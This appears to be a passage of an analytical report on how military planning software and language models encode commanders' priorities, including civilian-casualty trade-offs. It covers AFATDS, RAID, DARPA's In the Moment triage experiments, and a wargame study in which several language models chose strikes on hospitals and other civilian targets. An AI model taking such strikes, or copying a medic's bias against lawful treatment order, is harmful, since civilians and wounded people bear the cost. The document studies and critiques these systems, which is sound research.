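Filcek tested whether this mattered by varying the weight on each of the four main groups of factors across the range the experts had given. The order of the top three aircraft mixes changed only once. That is reassuring, but the aircraft ratings were notional. He also varied only one group's weight at a time, adjusting the others in proportion, so the test does not show whether each organisation's full set of weights would have led to the same choice.

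If an expert's value function changed the ranking of the top mixes and the expert refused to alter the function, Filcek also planned to remove all of that expert's functions and record the dissent anonymously. He never had to apply this rule, but it could have created a consensus by excluding the person who disagreed. Showing experts the average has a subtler risk, because the average can act as an anchor. Experts who move towards it may have been persuaded, or may just not want to stand out.

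### Keeping the disagreement visible

The average of a group's views can be a view that nobody in the group holds. *Applying Subject Matter Expert (SME) Elicitation Techniques to TRAC Studies* (Teter, 2014), written for the US Army's TRADOC Analysis Center, includes a sample result for a new technology scored from 1 to 100. The mean and median are both 50.5, but the standard deviation is 50.1, so about half the voters must have scored it near 1 and half near 100. Teter also reports a measure of consensus, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0, as in this example, when the group splits evenly between the two extremes.

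The Army used the measure in a 2014 study of cutting its fleet of trucks and other wheeled vehicles. Six groups totalling 87 experts rated the risk and acceptability of three courses of action, and analysts flagged any question on which consensus fell below 60 percent. A single Army-wide average would have hidden a difference between groups on the overall acceptability of one option, where consensus was 100 percent among the artillery and fires experts but 53 percent among those responsible for movement and manoeuvre.

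But agreement doesn't guarantee quality. In another of Teter's examples, experts rated how well one solution would close several gaps in the Army's capabilities. On a scale from 1 to 4, it averaged 3.14 for one gap and 2.86 for another. Teter's effectiveness score, which rewards agreement, was higher for the second gap because the experts agreed more closely about it. A decision aid should therefore report agreement separately from a plan's score.

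These experts were mostly making forecasts, where averaging is better justified because independent errors can cancel out. Differences in values do not cancel out this way, so preserving them matters more.

Australian defence analysts avoid forcing agreement. In *Pragmatic Expert Elicitation for Defence Capability Analysis*, Donohoo, Chisholm and Barles describe workshops in which naval experts discuss a task, then score it privately on a five-point scale and write down their reasons. The experts then comment and vote anonymously on each other's arguments. This resembles one Delphi round, but the analysts study the remaining disagreement and report it to the client. Most workshops have fewer than 20 participants, too few for much statistical analysis, so the written reasons are often more informative than the average score. Analysts could use the same process for commanders' weights, although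 the workshop participants were not weighing lives.

For the bridge, a staff could report that plan A ranks first under commander 1's weights, plan C under commander 2's, and plan B across a wide range of compromises. It could also report the range between the two commanders' weights on each criterion: 0.05 to 0.55 for the mission, 0.05 to 0.45 for own force and 0.40 to 0.50 for civilians. These ranges show that the commanders nearly agree about civilians and disagree mainly about speed and soldiers' lives. They don't determine which plan to choose, because each of the three ranks first somewhere within them.

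The staff can then work on that dispute directly. If they could change plan B so that it took 20 hours instead of 24 and lost 5 soldiers instead of 12, with the same civilian toll, both commanders would rank it first and nobody would need to average their weights.

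## How are weights built into planning software?

After a commander chooses weights, a programmer has to code them into the software, and the same weights can produce different recommendations depending on how the programmer does this. Three older military systems have detailed public descriptions. One used weights to rank targets and another to grade trials. Only the third, a Canadian research prototype, used them to compare whole courses of action.

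### Four encodings

The simplest way to build in weights is to have the program score each plan with the additive value model and pick the one with the highest total. A gain on any criterion can then make up for a loss on another.

A penalty subtracts points from a plan's score when the plan does something undesirable. For example, the program might subtract 0.01 for each expected civilian death above 20. Before scoring starts, a hard limit removes every plan that breaks it. Plan A for the bridge, the immediate attack behind heavy artillery, has 30 expected civilian deaths, so a limit of 20 removes it whatever the weights. The table shows which plan ranks first under each encoding.

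| Weights on delay, own deaths, civilian deaths | Score alone | Penalty above 20 civilian deaths | Limit of 20 civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.33, 0.42 (from the interview) | B | B | B |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | A | B | B |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | A | A | B |
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | C | C | C |

In the third row, plan A scores 0.90 and plan B 0.53, and the penalty takes only 0.10 off plan A. The penalty would have to be almost four times as large to put plan B first. A penalty that is large enough with one commander's weights may therefore be too small with another's, while the limit works with all of them. The weights still determine which of the remaining plans ranks first. Plan B beats plan C unless the weight on own deaths is greater than the weight on delay plus 0.35 times the weight on civilian deaths.

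The drawback of a limit is that a small change in a forecast can exclude the top-ranked plan. With the weights from the interview, plan A ranks first with a score of 0.708 if the staff forecasts 20 civilian deaths, but the program excludes it if they forecast 21. No forecast of civilian deaths is accurate enough to justify that difference. The program also still needs a weight on civilian deaths, because a limit does not distinguish between plans that meet it, even if one would kill more civilians than another.

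The fourth encoding is a priority table. It lists options or concerns in order, and the program picks the best match for the first entry. In the bridge example, the program selects plan A if speed is listed first. Officers can easily read and change the table, but like any strict ordering, it doesn't account for how much the plans differ.

Commanders often mix these forms in their orders without saying so. In a fictional example from *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle. He orders it to put concealment above speed and to notify him if a change of route adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 percent detour, the message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves afterwards. That seems the right result for the soldier, but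 the program treated the 5 percent as a number it could exceed for a good enough reason, which is closer to a penalty than a limit. The programmer has to know which one the commander means, especially if the number is a ceiling on civilian deaths.

### Target values in AFATDS

The Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) is US Army and Marine Corps software for handling requests for fire. Two Army captains explained its settings in 1996 in Field Artillery, the artillery branch's professional bulletin.

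The program first filters the requests. It recommends denying a mission if, for example, the report is too old, another observer has already reported the target, or the commander has excluded that type of target. It then gives each remaining mission a value from 0 to 100, using four weighted criteria:

- whether the target is already in the fire plan
- which observer or sensor reported it
- whether it lies in an area that the commander has marked as important
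- what type of target it is.

The number for target type comes from two tables. The commander gives each of 13 categories a weight from 0 to 100, and a second weight to each type on his list of high-payoff targets. For a high-payoff target, AFATDS averages the two weights. For any other target, it halves the category weight. Whoever wrote this formula therefore made part of the value judgement for the commander, because a target type that is not on his list can get at most 50 for its type, even if he gives its category 100.

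Cutoff values determine which weapons AFATDS considers. To set one, an operator can enter a practice mission against the least important type of target that the commander would still want artillery to engage, and use the resulting value as the minimum for artillery. For targets below that value, the program considers mortars. The program also has a priority table of weapons for each type of target. A commander might list mortars first against a heavy machine gun and artillery first against armoured personnel carriers.

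None of the four criteria concerns harm to civilians. The program checks each mission against unit boundaries and coordination measures, which include no-fire areas. If a mission violates one, AFATDS sends an approval request to the unit that set the restriction and stops processing the mission until the unit answers. Hughes (1995), in *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*, describes a mission that would send missiles through a reserved air corridor. The operator sees an amber warning, and a liaison team at the air headquarters then accepts or refuses the mission. A staff could protect a hospital by drawing a no-fire area around it, but a family in an unmarked house would not affect the mission's value.

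The values can also determine which missions a person reviews. In one example in Field Artillery, the commander has AFATDS hold for review every mission against a target type worth less than 50. He can let missions against more important targets, such as tanks, go straight to the guns, which saves time where speed matters most. But because the values leave out civilians, the missions that skip review may be the ones that endanger civilians most.

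### RAID and the weights that grade

Weights can be used to evaluate a system without influencing its decisions. In 2005 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested software called RAID that predicted an enemy's moves in a city up to 30 minutes ahead and recommended responses. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports the results of two experiments.

In each simulated battle, a commander led 18 four-man teams and five armoured vehicles against experienced wargamers controlling 20 enemy teams. He fought each scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID's advice and once with a staff of four experts. The wargamers didn't know which they were facing. Both sides knew where everyone was, which no real commander does.

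The experimenters scored each battle on progress towards the mission, enemy deaths, friendly losses and collateral casualties. They tuned the weights to each type of mission, and operational experts reviewed the weights. In a mission to defend buildings, for example, the score depended heavily on how quickly the troops reached the buildings and how little fire the buildings took. RAID, the planning software, received the commander's priorities and objectives separately from these weights. Raising the scoring weight on civilian casualties would therefore not have made RAID recommend moves that were safer for civilians.

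In the second experiment, commanders averaged 75.5 points with RAID and 72.3 with the human staff over nine pairs of battles. Ownby and Kott report a statistical significance of 81 percent, below the usual 95. Over both experiments, RAID scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs. If the two were equally good, chance would give RAID at least 11 wins about a quarter of the time. The results are consistent with the programme's modest goal of matching a larger staff, but they are weak evidence that RAID was better.

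A combined score also hides the trade-offs behind it. A three-point gain might come from faster progress with more civilian casualties, or from slower progress with fewer. Different weights could have put the human staff ahead.

Grading weights can influence a system during development. DARPA's key goal in every phase was for a small staff with RAID to score as high as a large staff without it, which gave the developers a reason to improve whatever raised the score. If developers train a program directly on such a score, the grading weights set the program's priorities.

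### A Canadian tool with a veto

*Explanations for a Decision Support System Based on MCDA* (Bélanger and Martel, 2006) describes a tool from Canada's defence research agency that ranks courses of action. In its peacetime example, an air operations centre responds to drug smugglers who have entered Canadian airspace. An analyst identified 14 criteria from the concerns of the centre's staff, including the likelihood of losing military personnel and the possibility of damaging anything other than the target. Each commander can weight the criteria differently.

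The tool compares the plans in pairs. For each pair, it calculates how well the ratings support the claim that plan *a* is at least as good as plan *b*:

$$\sigma(a,b)=C(a,b)\prod_{j=1}^{n}\left[1-D_j(a,b)^3\right]$$

Here *C(a,b)* is the total weight of the criteria on which *a* does at least as well as *b*, with partial credit where it falls just short. *D_j* is the strength of the objection to *a* on criterion *j*. It stays at 0 while *a* is only slightly worse than *b*, then rises to 1 when the gap reaches a veto threshold. A single objection of 1 reduces the product to zero. Because the formula cubes *D_j*, an objection of 0.5 reduces the support by only an eighth, so objections have most of their effect when the gap is near the threshold.

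At the bridge, plan A does better than plan B on delay and own deaths, which together have 0.58 of the weight in the interview. Without a veto, the support for ranking A at least as high as B is therefore 0.58. A veto threshold of 20 civilian deaths reduces the support to zero, because plan A has 25 more expected civilian deaths than plan B.

Unlike the hard limit of 20, this veto applies to the difference in civilian deaths between two plans. If every plan for the bridge killed 100 more civilians, a fixed veto threshold would work as before, and the tool would still rank one of the plans first. An army that wants to cap total civilian deaths needs a separate limit.

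The weights also mean something different here than in the additive model. Once one plan is clearly worse than another on a criterion, the size of the gap no longer affects *C*, so each weight acts like a block of votes. A staff that copied the commander's swing weights into this tool would be using answers he gave to a different question. Adding or removing a plan can also change the other plans' final scores, much as it can in the US Army's decision matrix.

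Prospective users who did not know the method had little interest in its intermediate tables. They wanted to know why the top plan was the best compromise, so Bélanger and Martel designed automatic explanations of the ranking. The explanations do not cover how a plan got its rating for collateral damage, which a commander might most want to examine.

Other tools range from spreadsheets to automatic planners. Randall and Coady (2018), in *Facilitating the use of decision matrices for operational planning*, describe an Excel workbook that helps Royal Canadian Navy staffs compare plans. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, propose software that generates and evaluates thousands of plans for a mechanised battalion during a battle. No commander can read thousands of plans, so the choice depends largely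 on the rule used to shorten the list.

### Weights calculated from simulations

A commander cannot judge every option when a simulation tests thousands of them. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose calculating the weights from the simulation's results. They work at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, and the US Defense Department partly funded the research.

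In their invented example, an autonomous weapon has two attributes. "Force protection" approximates the military advantage of engaging a target, and a higher score for "proportionality" means the weapon is more likely to be allowed to engage. The researchers simulated many situations within two broad scenarios to see which scenario suited the weapon better.

| | Force protection, mean (variance) | Proportionality, mean (variance) |
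|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 (7.0) | 4 (1.0) |
| Scenario 2 | 8 (2.5) | 10 (4.0) |

Each attribute's weight depends on the share of its variance that comes from each scenario. The shares are 0.74 and 0.26 for force protection, and 0.20 and 0.80 for proportionality. Three formulas turn these shares into weights. One uses entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. Another measures how far the shares are from an expert's earlier estimates. The last compares an attribute's entropy with that of the other attributes.

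| Formula | Weights on force protection, proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54, 0.46 | **9.94** | 8.92 |
| Distance from the expert's estimates | 0.07, 0.93 | 4.77 | **9.86** |
| Entropy compared with other attributes | 0.50, 0.50 | **9.5** | 9.0 |

The ranking flips with the choice of formula, and each formula behaves oddly. The paper starts from the idea that an attribute deserves less weight if its variance is similar for all the options. But entropy is highest when the shares are equal, so the entropy formula gives such an attribute more weight. The comparison formula gives any two attributes equal weights, whatever the data. If their entropies are *E₁* and *E₂*, the raw weights before rescaling are identical:

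$$E_1-(1-E_2)=E_2-(1-E_1)=E_1+E_2-1$$

The formula that uses the expert's estimates gives an attribute more weight the further those estimates are from the simulated result. For proportionality, the expert estimated shares of 0.1 and 0.9, while the simulation produced 0.2 and 0.8. If the expert's estimates had matched the simulation exactly, proportionality would have received a weight of zero.

Variance across simulated situations measures how unpredictable a result is rather than how much it matters, and better formulas would not solve this main problem. Suppose one plan kills about 40 civilians in every run and another kills hardly any. Deaths barely vary within either plan, so on the paper's premise they should get little weight, although they are the most important difference between the two. Simulating more deaths cannot show how bad a civilian's death is compared with a soldier's.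 Swing weighting also takes account of spread, but it then asks a person how much that spread matters.

Akay and colleagues accept that their weights are not the same as a person's view of importance. They reply that the commander has already given that view by approving the measures and their ranges. But if the ranges already express his priorities, the program should simply add the scores. Multiplying them by 0.07 and 0.93 changes the exchange rates he approved.

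They also have a person design the measures before the simulation and choose from a few options after it. This is a real safeguard, though the commander never sees the options the weights eliminated. The safeguard would disappear in another use the paper suggests, in which an autonomous weapon runs simulations, calculates its own weights and then fires or holds fire.

### Programming the proportionality test

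Some researchers have tried to write the legal test itself into software. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, outline a hypothetical targeting system. It discards options that break a treaty, miss the commander's goals or fail one of several legal tests, and then ranks whatever is left by military advantage. An attack passes the proportionality test if

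$$\frac{IH}{MA}\le p$$

where *IH* is the expected incidental harm to civilians, *MA* is the expected military advantage and *p* is the highest lawful ratio. Kwik and colleagues leave the value of *p* open. It is essentially the coefficient that the Israeli survey team could not get from experts.

In this design, people also score the possible results of attacks for values such as military advantage and civilian life, and machine learning extends the scores to new cases. If the scorers doubled all their scores for military advantage, every ratio of harm to advantage would halve, which has the same effect as doubling *p*. A lawyer who checked only *p* would not notice. Kwik and colleagues want the legal tests to be explainable but allow less transparent methods for the inputs, so lawyers could read a test without being able to trace the numbers it depends on.

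The proposal uses the same ratio for the duty to minimise harm, selecting the option with the least harm per unit of advantage. By that rule, an attack with a harm of 10 and an advantage of 100 beats one with a harm of 1 and an advantage of 8, although the second does a tenth of the harm. A commander might have good reasons to choose the first attack, but he would need to show that the second was not a practicable way to achieve his aim, and the ratio doesn't test that. The proposal is meant to show that such rules can be programmed in principle, not that a working system is feasible.

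Maathuis and Scharringa, in *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, trained a model that combines a neural network with rules that use words such as "low" and "high". Under one rule, an attack is highly disproportional if it causes few injuries but many deaths, damages civilian objects and brings very little military advantage. The four versions of the model matched the answers in the data in 61 to 72 percent of cases.

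The paper does not explain who decided which answers were correct. That matters more than the percentages, because even a model with perfect accuracy would only reproduce the judgement of whoever labelled the cases. The percentages also don't show how often the model approved an attack labelled disproportionate, which is a much worse mistake than rejecting a lawful one.

### What is public about Maven

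Far less is known about the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon platform that identifies potential targets. It is unclear from Hudson's description whether it also ranks targets or plans, or how. It might use a weighted score, a priority table or a pattern learned from past decisions. A commander could inspect and change the settings of a score or a table. A learned ranking would be harder to correct because it would carry over the priorities and mistakes of the people who made the past decisions.

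### Choices outside the weights

Even if a commander sets every weight himself, the casualty estimate can lead to a ranking that conflicts with his priorities. Suppose a program counts people whom a blast kills directly but leaves out those who die later under collapsed buildings. If this lowers plan A's forecast from 30 civilian deaths to 18 and leaves the other forecasts unchanged, plan A passes the limit of 20 and ranks first with a score of 0.729, even though nobody has changed the weights or the limit.

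Defaults for missing information can have a similar effect. In the example from Akay and colleagues, the weapon's sensors detect 92 percent of non-combatants. A program that treats "none detected" as "none present" leaves the other 8 percent out of the score, whatever weight the commander gives to civilian lives. A safer default would add an allowance for people the sensors miss, or stop for a human check.

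A staff can look for such errors by entering invented plans into the finished software, much as AFATDS operators used practice missions to set their cutoffs. For the bridge, a tester could switch off the limit and enter two plans with the same delay. One plan kills 10 soldiers and no civilians. The other kills no soldiers, and the tester gradually raises the number of civilians it kills. With the commander's weights, the ranking should flip at 16 civilian deaths. If it flips at 32, someone has probably widened the range for civilian deaths from 40 to 80 without asking the commander to score it again.

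## Can a language model be set to follow a commander's values?

Researchers have set language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to imitate the priorities of individual military medics, and the medics usually preferred the result to an unadjusted model. The experiments tested triage, which means choosing whom to treat first when there are too many casualties to treat at once. They did not test command decisions, such as comparing battle plans or deciding how many civilian deaths to accept, so they are evidence about the technique but not about its use in command.

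The planning tools in the previous section used scores that people or formulas supplied. A language model can instead read a written description of a situation and judge the options itself. For a commander's values to affect the result, the developer has to build them into that judgement or apply them afterwards.

### The In the Moment programme

The experiments are part of DARPA's In the Moment programme. Its hypothesis, according to DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, is that people will be more willing to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm that matches the way they decide. A difficult decision is one that has no correct answer and on which trusted decision-makers disagree (DARPA, 2023). The programme defines trust as willingness to delegate (Turek, *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, 2024).

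A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers write dilemmas that have no agreed answer.
2. A participant chooses what to do in each one, and the researchers score the choices on a few named attributes.
3. They set a model to the participant's profile and have it choose in dilemmas of the same kind.
4. They calculate how closely the model's choices match the participant's.
5. The participant reads the choices of several unnamed decision-makers, rates how much to trust each, and says which one should take over.

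McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results for four attributes:

- merit focus, how far someone's priorities depend on whether a patient is morally responsible for what happened
- affiliation focus, how far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own military unit
- personal safety, how far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous
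- search or stay, whether someone looks for more casualties or keeps treating the ones already found.

Affiliation focus and personal safety come closest to force protection, but both differ from it. Affiliation focus affects who gets scarce care, not whom a commander sends into danger. Personal safety concerns risk to the medic, and an officer can be reckless with his own life but very careful with his soldiers' lives. None of the four attributes measures how someone weighs the mission or the harm his own side causes to civilians.

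DARPA says there is no standard set of attributes. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues began with a 10-person study that scored how much people put mission success first, described in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (2025). Their later tests of trust used two other attributes, the number of lives saved and the quality of life that survivors could expect. British trials in October 2025 combined those two with merit and affiliation, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a news story from Dstl, the UK defence ministry's laboratory.

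### Did the medics trust a model that matched them?

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, and reported results for 64. The adjusted models matched their target profiles better than an unadjusted baseline did, both on each of the four attributes and on real participants' profiles that combined all four.

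Participants trusted a decision-maker slightly more when its choices were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the model matched a single attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, so alignment accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. The effect was small even though the researchers deliberately included both well-matched and badly matched models in the single-attribute test, which makes a correlation easier to detect.

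However, when participants had to choose between an aligned model and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time. The two results are compatible because some people rate everyone higher than others do, which adds variation unrelated to alignment. A forced choice removes that variation, so even a slight preference is enough to decide it. Participants were only choosing between models, so the result does not show that medics would prefer delegating to the aligned model over delegating to a colleague or treating the patients themselves.

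Cohn and colleagues had more trouble finding an effect. In a trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The team then shortened the scenarios and showed participants an estimate of how badly each patient was hurt. This time alignment predicted trust for the number of lives saved, but not for quality of life. When the team applied a new way of scoring people's profiles to the same data, alignment predicted trust for both. The new method may well be better, but rescoring data after a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely, so the last finding needs to be tested on a new sample.

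Measuring a profile also takes many questions. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate one needs 30 to 50 dilemmas per person in each scenario. They used about 12 per attribute in the first trial and six in the second, and filled the gaps statistically. Some evidence suggests that profiles capture more than a person's answers on a screen. McVay and colleagues found that profiles predicted whom participants treated first and whom they evacuated in a virtual-reality emergency.

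Participants in the British trials learned only afterwards that the "medic" they had judged was an AI, and Cohn and colleagues didn't tell their participants either. Withholding this was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the choices themselves. But an officer using a decision aid knows it is software, and that knowledge could raise or lower his trust by more than alignment does.

### Trust does not make a decision good

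People who trust a model because it chooses as they would will also trust one that shares their mistakes. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, ran a pilot study with 263 civilians who had no medical training. When the AI's choice agreed with a participant's own, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. Given the participants' lack of training, their agreement was little evidence that the AI had made good triage choices. Explanations didn't fix this, because they increased trust mostly among people who already agreed with the AI.

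*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents a demonstration by Kitware, a software company that builds models for the programme. In one scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The thief has the worse injuries, and the unadjusted model treats him first. When told to reward moral merit, the model treats the other person first. By the programme's measure that is a success, because the model followed the profile. But the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. If the thief were an enemy soldier, a model that copied a medic's focus on merit would help the medic break the law.

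A commander who accepts too many civilian deaths would probably trust an aid that matched his priorities, but his superiors could not infer from his trust whether those priorities were acceptable. They would have to judge his value weights directly, and check separately that the plans were lawful and the forecasts accurate.

Shared values are only one part of the case for delegating decisions to an AI. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person would also consider how accurate the AI's beliefs are and which actions are open to it. A model that weighs values exactly as a commander does but has a bad casualty estimate can choose worse than one with slightly different weights and a good estimate. On this analysis, trusting an AI with every possible problem would require nearly perfect agreement on values and complete confidence in its beliefs. This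 matters for In the Moment because its second phase, which began in April 2025, is meant to lead to AI that decides without human supervision, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. That phase also extends the work to cyber security.

### How Kitware's system scores the options

Kitware first tried describing an attribute to the model and telling it to decide accordingly. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested this on 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, such as fairness and risk aversion. The cognitive scientist who wrote each scenario labelled its answers as showing a high or low level of the attribute, and at least one colleague reviewed the labels. The best model picked the matching answer 83 percent of the time when the target was high and 86 percent when it was low.

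Ravichandran and colleagues later repeated the exercise with four general-purpose models from 2024. A model that ignores the instructions gets about half the answers right, because the same choice counts as correct for one target and wrong for the opposite one. With instructions, the four models' average scores ranged from 66 to 75 percent, so even the best went against the profile in a quarter of cases. That is a high error rate for a program meant to stand in for one particular person, though newer models would probably do better.

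The company's newer approach takes the final choice away from the language model. As Adams, Hu and colleagues explain in *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the model reads all the options and scores each from 0 to 1 on how strongly it shows each attribute. A formula then picks the option whose scores are nearest to the person's target profile, which is the one with the smallest distance

$$d(a)=\sqrt{\sum_i \left(s_i(a)-t_i\right)^2}$$

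where *s_i(a)* is the model's score for option *a* on attribute *i*, and *t_i* is the person's target. An analyst can inspect every score, and can switch to another person's profile without running the model again.

This worked better than instructions alone, though not very well. In one test, models had to pick which of two chatbot answers better matched a target for qualities such as helpfulness and length, so guessing would be right half the time. A small model was right 59 percent of the time and a much larger one 68 percent. When the target included all five qualities, small models given it only as an instruction did no better than guessing.

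### Why these scores are not swing weights

Swing weights put a value on improvements, whereas Kitware's targets describe a style of deciding, and the program looks for the option that fits that style. This makes sense for choosing whether to search or stay, where neither end of the scale is better, but it can give absurd results when applied to deaths.

Suppose a commander's profile is 0.5 for protecting his troops and 0.8 for protecting civilians. The model gives one plan exactly those scores and a second plan 0.9 on both, because the second protects both groups better. The program picks the plan closest to the profile, so it chooses the first, at a distance of zero, over the second, at 0.41. An additive value model with positive weights would always pick the second, because a plan that scores higher on every criterion gets a higher total.

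The scores also aren't tied to a stated range of outcomes. A swing weight for the bridge covers the range from 0 to 40 civilian deaths, but nobody can say how many deaths separate a score of 0.6 from a score of 0.8. The model scores all the options together, which Adams and colleagues found slightly more accurate than scoring them one at a time. But a plan's score may then change when the staff adds another plan, as ranks do in the Army's decision matrix.

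Finally, the distance formula weights every attribute equally. Adams and colleagues leave uneven weights to future work, so the method includes no elicited measure of how a commander would trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. Kitware has since added a step that predicts which attributes matter to a given decision. If a developer used those predictions as weights, the software would set the commander's priorities.

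It would be better for a decision aid to use the language model only for criteria without a natural unit, such as political risk, with the worst and best levels described in words. Deaths and delay can be entered as forecasts, and the program can then apply the commander's swing weights with ordinary arithmetic. This remains a suggestion. McVay and colleagues say future research could explore how to help decision-makers understand the trade-offs between courses of action.

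### Models without a commander's values

If a headquarters installs a language model without eliciting anyone's priorities, the model's output will still reflect priorities from its training and instructions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) compared these priorities in GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1, both released in 2024, and Gemini-2.5, released in 2025. These models are now old, so the numbers below don't describe the ones an armed force would buy today.

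In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an air war for 14 turns. Every turn, each country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Five actions were strikes on plainly civilian targets, such as a hospital or refugee camp, and five were strikes on targets with both military and civilian uses, such as a power station. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, spread over three regions.

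To measure harm, he gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected civilian deaths per strike, averaged from three past attacks. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths, one on a railway station as 30 and one on a hospital as 210.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with a civilian strike | Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 |
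|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two thirds | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one third | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one sixth | 12.5 | 23.3 |

*Deaths per strike cover civilian and dual-use targets only.*

Every model chose some strikes that the rule of distinction forbids, and the expected harm per strike rose as the war went on. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. That seems right, although the samples were small. For the number of civilian strikes, only the gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically reliable.

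The rates are far too high for a planning tool, but they are less alarming when compared with the number of actions available. Six countries with three actions each over 14 turns could take 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 attacked civilians in little more than 1 percent of the available moves. Picking actions at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per simulation. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression.

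Each target came with one fixed number of expected deaths, so no model had to choose between a strike on a bridge with 5 expected deaths and the same strike with 50. The expected deaths therefore also can't be read as a casualty threshold or as an exchange rate between deaths and military gain. A model might pick the railway station because it gives the military gain a lot of weight, because it gives the passengers' deaths little weight, or because it didn't take the passengers into account.

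Drinkall also had no human decisions to compare with the models'. A benchmark would be much more informative if officers played the same scenarios. DARPA has a separate programme, ASIMOV, to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military use of an autonomous system is and how ready the system is to handle it.

### Can a model learn a commander's values from his past choices?

Learning values from records of past decisions would spare commanders the interview and the discomfort of naming an exchange rate between values. Part of the technology exists. One system that Cohn and colleagues tested retrieves earlier triage decisions that people with a similar profile made in similar medical circumstances, and adapts them to the new patient. But a commander's choice depends on what he believed and what his orders allowed, as well as on what he valued.

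In an invented record of an attack on a village, the staff forecast 20 civilian and 2 soldier deaths if the commander used artillery, and 5 civilian and 7 soldier deaths if he sent infantry. The plans were otherwise equal, and he chose artillery. He accepted 15 more civilian deaths to save 5 soldiers, so a program would infer that he treats one soldier's death as at least as bad as 3 civilian deaths.

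But suppose he knew that the village had deep cellars and thought the shelling would kill only 6 civilians. By his own forecast, he accepted one more civilian death to save 5 soldiers. He could have made that choice even if he considered a soldier's death no worse than a civilian's, or much less bad. And if his superiors had forbidden infantry assaults that week, we could infer nothing about his values from his choice.

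More records would not solve the problem if the same thing distorted all of them. Even over a thousand decisions, a commander who always thinks the official casualty estimates are too high will look exactly like one who cares less about civilians. Casualty thresholds create a similar ambiguity. If strikes with more than 10 expected deaths need a general's approval, officers in a hurry will avoid them, and a program may wrongly attribute this to moral conviction. It would then keep avoiding such strikes, or permitting those with 10 or fewer expected deaths, after the threshold had changed.

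Experiments can control for much of this. In the triage studies, everyone reads the same scenario, and the injury estimates that Cohn and colleagues added probably made participants' beliefs about the patients more alike. Real operations can't be controlled this way, but a headquarters could record the missing information.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) takes this approach to medical AI. It asks a model how likely a patient is to need emergency care, and asks separately what the patient should do. Together the answers show how the model weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral. If a missed emergency is *r* times as bad, the model should refer a patient whenever the probability *p* of an emergency satisfies

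$$p\,r>1-p,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1}{1+r}$$

A model that starts referring patients at a 20 percent probability of an emergency treats a missed emergency as four times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The researchers also gave the models seven different ratios in plain language, which makes it possible to check whether a model acts on the ratio it receives. A staff could check a planning aid in the same way, by stating an exchange rate and testing the aid on invented plans like those in the previous section.

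Commanders could do the equivalent by writing down their own casualty forecast before they choose a plan, along with the plans they rejected and any limits or orders that applied. Those records would still only set bounds on an exchange rate, but an analyst could use them in the next interview to ask the commander about any decision that doesn't fit the weights he states.

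## Who is accountable when weights drive a recommendation?

The commander who approves a strike is legally responsible for it, and so is his state. Much less law covers the analyst who chose a range or the officers whose weights went into an average, although their choices can determine which plan ranks first. When a bad recommendation comes from several people's small decisions, an investigator may find that only the person who trusted the result clearly did wrong.

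### Tracing one recommendation

Suppose a new commander takes over at the bridge and relies on a decision aid. An analyst has loaded it with weights averaged from earlier commanders' answers, and these weights happen to match those from the original interview. A staff officer then widens the range for civilian deaths from 0–40 to 0–80 to include a fourth plan, but doesn't adjust the weights. As the earlier calculation showed, the aid now ranks plan A, the immediate attack behind heavy artillery, first. The commander approves it, and 30 civilians die, as the staff had forecast. With the old range, the aid would have ranked plan B first, which had five expected civilian deaths.

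| Person | What they could know | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Planner who chose the criteria and ranges | Which kinds of harm the model leaves out | The criteria and ranges, before anyone gives weights |
| Earlier commanders | Their own priorities in the operations they had in mind | Their answers, but not how others reuse them |
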